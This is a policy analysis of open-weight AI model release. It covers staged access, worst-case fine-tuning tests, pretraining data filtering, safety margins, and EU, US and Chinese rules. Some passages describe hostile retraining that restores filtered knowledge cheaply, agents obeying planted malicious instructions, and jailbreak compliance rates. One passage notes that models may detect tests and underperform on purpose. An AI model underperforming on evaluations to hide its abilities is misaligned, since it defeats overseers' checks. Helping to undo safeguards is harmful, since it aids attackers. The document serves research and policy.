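More recently, developers have mostly either staged access instead or released models without staging. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and the gpt-oss models on the day they announced them. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Commey's account of the release includes no safety findings from those eleven days. AISI had said in July that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Its results could then help defenders prepare, but would come too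 late to affect the decision to publish.

Eleven days is also very short for a head start. Even if Moonshot had reserved them for defenders, the defenders would have had only about a 7% chance of being protected in time, based on Commey's baseline figures. Commey suggests tying such a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important programs covered, rather than to a fixed number of days. That would be closer to the rule for crops, where a stage ends when the results justify the next one.

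Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was closer to the sequence used for crops. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The account, which Z.AI helped write, omits what the partners found and whether any result could have stopped the release.

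### Testing for the worst case

Developers learn little about altered copies of a model from hosted access, so they need other evidence before they publish its weights. In worst-case testing, a developer acts as an attacker would, privately making the model as dangerous as it can and measuring the result.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the company wanted to answer before it published the models in August 2025. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, OpenAI uses that label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

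For the experiments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They gave the larger gpt-oss model extra training in biology and, separately, in hacking, and kept the resulting models private. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from High capability in it.

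| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests measured | Unwritten laboratory know-how, finding errors in written procedures, working out why an experiment failed, and long answers about biological threats | Puzzles from hacking competitions and attacks on five simulated networks |
| Compared with o3, OpenAI's closed model | One point better on one of the four tests, worse on the other three | Never better. Neither model got through any network without hints |
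| Compared with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Clearly better on one test, about level or slightly ahead on the others | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability, so a model that did no better than o3 should be below it too. In separate biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

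Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over competing open models, and therefore its marginal risk, because they gave those models no extra training. But a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because they used a fairly small training dataset and simple software tools, and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

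METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight. METR considered six of the recommendations most urgent and judged five of those fully implemented. For example, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures, the area where its models were furthest behind human experts.

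METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the published scores were low enough.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says this did not change its conclusions. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review is evidence about the quality of the tests and not an endorsement of the release.

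Worst-case testing can understate the risk if the testers imagine too limited an attacker. METR points out that OpenAI's definition of the worst case excluded, for example, a biology start-up that did major retraining for its own purposes and then published the result for others to build on. The findings also go out of date quickly. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network unaided, and a year later Kimi K3 did so once in ten runs. The networks were different, but the gpt-oss study still doesn't show that a newer open model is safe to publish.

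### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Worst-case tests would be more reassuring if models contained less harmful knowledge for attackers to recover. Safeguards that developers add after training tend to suppress this knowledge without erasing it, so a little further training can restore it. If the model was never trained on the harmful material, an attacker has to add the knowledge from the beginning.

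O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, using a list of key terms and, in one version, a small program that checked the flagged documents. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

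The researchers then trained the models on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text quickly undid the alternative safeguards but did not weaken the effect of filtering. Resistance to unrelated training matters because ordinary users often retrain open models for harmless purposes and can disable a safeguard by accident.

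More careful filtering cannot stop a model from using a fact it has not learned if someone includes the relevant document in the question. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document may not need the model much. They also tried adding a second safeguard, which made the models worse at using such documents, but no combination of safeguards withstood several attacks used together. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

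The models were also deliberately undertrained and small; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The evidence from larger commercial developers is mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to chance, and kept the model's useful abilities. But when OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar one without the cut, so removing only part of the data may not be enough.

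Filtering is probably a better defence against opportunists than against a state laboratory, because reversing it takes data and skill as well as computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already has suitable data and the skill to use them could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless substitute they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000 to build.

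Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely changed on other proteins. As model size increased, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Restoring the lost abilities cost no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had warned that attackers might recover what filtering removed from such models.

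Two newer methods go further than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at medicine. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to restore the lost ability. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with size. Even so, the attacker needed only about 2 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the original training text.

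*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method meant to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch off. This would suit a staged release, because one training run could produce a full version for trusted users and a version without those modules for publication. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, has not tested the method on leading models and says that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking may be one of them, since good programmers know much of what hackers know.

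### The margin of safety

If safeguards in the weights may fail, a developer needs to leave a margin for error when deciding how capable a model it can publish. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI bases this margin on four dimensions.

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and who will be able to oversee it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from ordinary users to well-funded teams, and including accidents.
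- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should cross it at a lower capability level than a closed one, because the loss of monitoring and the spread of altered copies worsen the first two dimensions. For the third, they want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do, rather than how it behaves on the day of release.

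Suppose that a government will accept at most 100 units of expected harm a year, and that the safeguards on a hosted service prevent 80% of the harm a model would otherwise do. The developer could then host a model that would do 500 units of harm without safeguards. If it publishes the weights and those safeguards disappear, the limit falls to 100. If its tests typically reveal only two thirds of what a model can do, it should publish only models that test at 67 units or below.

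The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and a red model stays private until it passes a new assessment. The reasoning is sound, but the framework has no figures like those EPA's assessors use. They divide an animal dose by ten and then by ten again, so a company knows what dose to stay below. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so the developer decides how large the margin should be.

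A developer could also count the same danger twice when setting the margin. If it has measured its model after hostile retraining, the results already account for retraining, and it should not lower the trigger again for that reason. The lack of monitoring and the larger number of potential attackers would still justify a lower trigger.

Resilience is also hard to apply, because under the framework the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer could use the least prepared country as its standard, which might rule out almost any capable model, or accept that some places will bear more risk than others. Open weights may also improve resilience by giving defenders better tools, so Tse and colleagues would let the triggers rise over time if that happens.

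Even a well-chosen margin binds only the developer that adopts it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can keep a model private as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. The paper proposes tiers of openness that would put the burden of proof on developers, who would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

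### What tests and monitoring miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because other testers or tools might bring out an ability the test missed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a better attack than theirs might have got more out of the filtered models.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training, its tools or how people access it. By that standard, moving from hosted access to published weights should trigger new tests. But once the weights are public, other people make most of the changes, and nobody has to repeat the tests when someone connects the model to a new tool.

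AI models are getting better at telling a test from real use, so they may behave differently when tested. Crop regulators do not have this problem, because a maize plant in a trial plot grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Worst-case testing, which trains a model to score as high as possible, probably makes it harder for the model to underperform deliberately, but does not guarantee that it won't. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, which would let them look for signs of hidden ability as well as read the model's answers. They also want developers to disclose whether anyone checks the model's step-by-step reasoning or only its final output.

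Monitoring after release is weak for crops too, as the reliance on farmers' questionnaires for MON 810 shows. But a crop leaves evidence that outsiders can collect without the grower's help, such as the oilseed rape on North Dakota's roadsides or the StarLink maize in taco shells. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may leave no comparable trace. Developers can put a hidden signal, or watermark, in the text a model generates or in its weights, but users can remove both with some effort.

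The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. A developer can study how people abuse similar hosted models, and researchers can examine the altered versions that people post on public platforms. The largest of these platforms, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Platforms can remove a dangerous version or ask users to identify themselves, but the restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Outside researchers may also find faults that the developer missed, but a corrected version helps only the people who install it.

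European authorities can still restrict a GM crop after approving it, or refuse to renew its consent. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures for others to take, such as hardening the systems an attacker would target.

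## Rules for releasing model weights in Europe, the United States and China

Since nobody can recall published weights, the rules that apply before publication matter most. The European Union, several American states and China now have such rules. Unlike the EU's rules for GM maize, none of them makes a developer wait until a regulator has found the product safe.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties: to write technical documentation for regulators, provide information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. Lawmakers reasoned that open models help research, and that anyone can already inspect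 the weights and the description of the architecture.

The licence has to be open. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, it cannot forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3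 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold, although it did at least as well as the Llama model on many tests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

An open licence does not exempt a developer whose model exceeds the threshold, because published weights do not show whether anyone has assessed the risks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, this notification is especially important for models that will be open, since compliance is harder to enforce after release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. Unless it succeeds, it must reduce systemic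 risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test the model, including by attacking it.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show that it complies another way. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Signatories assess nearly the same four kinds of risk that DeepSeek's later policy covers. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and release the model only if its risk stays within the limit. Their safeguards must be robust enough for the way they plan to distribute the model. The Code mentions hostile retraining as one attack to consider and lists holding back the weights at first as a possible safeguard.

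Two of the Code's provisions are weaker for open releases than they look. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. The Office could still ask for changes to a hosted model at that point, but people all over the world would already have copies of an open one. The Code also waives the duty to protect weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This marginal-risk reasoning has the same weakness as DeepSeek's lowest tier, because one careless release relaxes the rule for every developer with a less capable model.

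The duties began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights have been published, such an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not retrieve the existing ones.

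### The United States

In the United States, no federal statute requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that the decision to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". It recommends that the government encourage open models, for instance by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

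This matches the evidence-based position. The plan also keeps part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended in 2024, since it has government scientists evaluate leading models for national-security risks. But its main argument for openness is strategic. According to the plan, open models could become global standards in business and research, and those standards should be American. A government could accept that argument whatever it believed about the dangers of open models.

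The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, roughly defined as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The law applies to open releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

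California also chose a comparator, which is the information people can already find in sources other than AI models. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is available in similar form from those sources, but not if only an older open model provides it. This rule avoids some of the accumulation problem.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and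 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make developers produce evidence about risk but don't limit it. A developer that honestly reports a worrying result can still publish the weights if its own framework allows it. The state has to prove that the developer broke a duty, not that the model is dangerous. The revenue threshold also spares small companies, however capable their open models are. The laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

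### American objections to Chinese open models

The US government's support for open models does not extend to Chinese ones. CAISI, the federal testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

- **Security for the user.** AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their way. A company that lets an agent read its email has good reason to care about this.
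- **Misuse.** With a common trick for evading safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is weaker evidence about open release than it seems, because a determined attacker can train the refusals out of any open model, including an American one.
- **Political influence.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.
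- **Competition.** CAISI also compared performance and cost, which matter to buyers but have little to do with safety.

CAISI and its British counterpart later assessed misuse more directly by measuring what an attacker could do with Kimi K3.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, but call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

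The chairs' remedy suits concerns about dependence or hidden flaws, but it would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals can get Kimi K3 without a federal contract. Dependence on a downloaded model is also somewhat different from dependence on a foreign supplier who can cut off deliveries, because a company keeps its copy of the model, though it may lose access to the next version.

### China's draft export controls

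China may soon restrict that next version. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of technologies the country bans or restricts from export. Exporters would need a licence for a restricted technology.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

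- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

China's draft would also restrict models trained on "important data", whatever their size, and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security or the economy. Separate entries would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI.

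Size and rank are imperfect guides to danger, since a top-ten model might be harmless and an eleventh-ranked one might be very good at biology. A model could also stop being restricted just because ten others overtook it. The ranking condition makes sense for keeping a technological lead, but less sense for preventing attacks.

The ministry's spokesperson gave safety reasons for the revision in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), answers to journalists published by CCTV News. The spokesperson said that AI technology for generating malicious code could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it, and that AI must remain under human control. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*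 (2026) spoke instead of preventing the outflow of core technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to competition with Washington.

### What the Chinese draft means for open releases

The ministry's announcement excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would therefore not apply to Kimi K3, which is already public, even though its nearly three trillion parameters put it over the proposed size limit. The developer of a new model of the same size would need a licence, but the spokesperson said that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing and that companies could export almost as soon as they apply.

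The controls cover installing a restricted model locally abroad, but not access through an app or programming interface. They are less strict if the company installs the model on its own overseas cloud. A developer may therefore need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but gets an automatic licence to publish the same model to the whole world. This difference would be hard to justify as a precaution against misuse, and fits better with a wish to keep Chinese open models popular.

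One part of the system has been in force since 16 October. It requires companies to register before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it for use abroad. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they do not have to show that a model is safe. The registration covers the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value of the deal. These requirements suit a contract better than a public download with thousands of unknown recipients.

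Some investors and foreign analysts feared that these rules amounted to an "AI ban". Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, denied this in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translates the same passage to say that the companies "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights, which makes registration sound like permission. The Chinese wording does not say that, and Token Runner notes that registration is not a licence. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed the registration.

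Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still allowing open models while making clear that it can shut them off. This seems the most accurate reading, because an automatic licence is a light burden today, but officials can tighten an existing licensing system much faster than they can build a new one. Officials had reportedly considered harsher options. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June 2026 about options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no pressure to close their models, but it doubts that the consensus for openness will last.

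Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. Officials are more likely to change their minds over models that help people attack Chinese computer systems. If so, China may restrict open weights only after a model has shown that ability, which would be closer to the evidence-based approach than to the precautionary one.

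The comment period ended on 15 November. Token Runner had found neither an amended draft nor a final list by 28 October. Registration remains compulsory until the revised list takes effect.

### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duty before publishing weights | Burden of proof | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary open model | General-purpose model under an open licence | Copyright policy and summary of training data | On the Commission, to show a breach | Light rules unless there is reason to expect serious harm |
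| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks | On the developer, to justify its view that the risk is acceptable | Precautionary, but without prior approval |
| US federal government | None | None | On the government, if it wants a restriction | Evidence-based, with a strong strategic motive |
| California, and New York from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risks | On the state, to show a breach | Evidence-based, with duties to produce the evidence |
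| China, now | Technology on the draft list | Register | On nobody, as far as safety is concerned | Information-gathering before controls |
| China, as proposed | At least 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Obtain an automatic licence (models trained on core data may not leave) | On the developer, to obtain the licence, but apparently without proof of safety | A mixture of precaution, state security and industrial policy |

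The EU comes closest to the justification reading of the precautionary principle, because officials can require action based on a presumed risk. But the developer makes the first judgement about its own model.

### Tiered release and public funding

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness in which publication would depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. Developers could fully open models with little dangerous ability, might release more capable ones to vetted users first, and would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. DeepSeek's policy and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI have a similar structure, but in both cases the developer judges its own evidence. A government would have to decide who places a model in a tier, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, to turn such a scheme into law.

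American chemical law shows how much it matters whether a company can proceed when the regulator has not acted. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, it could generally go ahead if the EPA did not act in time. Congress then changed the law so that the EPA must reach a decision on the chemical's risk before production begins. For AI, the old rule would give testers a period to object to an open release. The new rule would come close to banning open release until a model is found safe, and a slow regulator could hold up harmless models for months.

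A government could apply the stricter rules only to models that score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities after hostile retraining. This would be better than a threshold based only on training computation, which would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. But someone would have to test every plausible candidate, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to release the weights before testing.

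Another proposal is for governments to pay for open models that are safer from the start. Some already fund open models for other reasons. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model. Governments could require grant recipients to do worst-case testing or to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the filtering need not cost much.

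A safe public model reduces what users lose when a regulator withholds a riskier one, although it does not stop anyone from downloading a dangerous model. In the release table, a regulator should withhold the product if the chance of harm is above about 9%. If a public model already gave legitimate users 70% of the benefit without helping attackers, the gain from releasing the riskier product would fall from 10 to 3, and the threshold would fall to 3/103, or about 3%. A public model that was years behind would not have this effect, because few people would accept it as a substitute, so it would need a lasting budget to stay up to date.

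### Does a restriction only move releases abroad?

Critics of national restrictions argue that if one country forbids a release, a developer in another will publish an equivalent model, so the first country loses an industry without becoming safer. Countries have regulated GM crops differently for long enough to test part of this argument.

In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. The next year, Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. Europe continued to import soybeans from farmers in the Americas, who kept planting GM crops.

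Strict importers influenced what farmers grew in other countries. In 2004 Monsanto shelved its herbicide-tolerant wheat, partly because American and Canadian growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Syngenta sold American farmers a Bt maize that China had not yet approved, and in late 2013 China began turning away shipments that contained it. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain companies. A country with a large market can therefore affect what farmers plant abroad, as long as its inspectors can test a cargo and refuse it.

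Nobody inspects a download the way officials inspect a cargo. The EU can threaten to fine a company that earns money in Europe, but a fine based on turnover would do little to deter a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing there. The closest equivalent to refusing a cargo is to regulate the businesses that host or use the model, as the House chairs' proposal on federal contracts would do. That might deprive a developer of legitimate customers, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the model.

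Harm from a released model also crosses borders more easily than harm from a GM crop, which makes the displacement objection stronger for AI than it was for crops. A European country that refuses to grow GM beet preserves the weeds in its own fields, whatever farmers do in Iowa. Refusing to let a domestic company publish a model does not protect the country's citizens from an attacker who uses a model published in China.

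Many countries can grow maize, but only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train a leading AI model. A country with several of these developers can therefore delay the release of a dangerous model by restricting them, even if no other country does the same. A restriction by a country with none achieves very little. Suppose three developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, each at a constant and independent rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait for the first release is then eight months. It rises to one year if a country stops one of the developers, and to two years if it stops two. Whether the delay is worth the lost benefits depends on whether defenders use the extra time.
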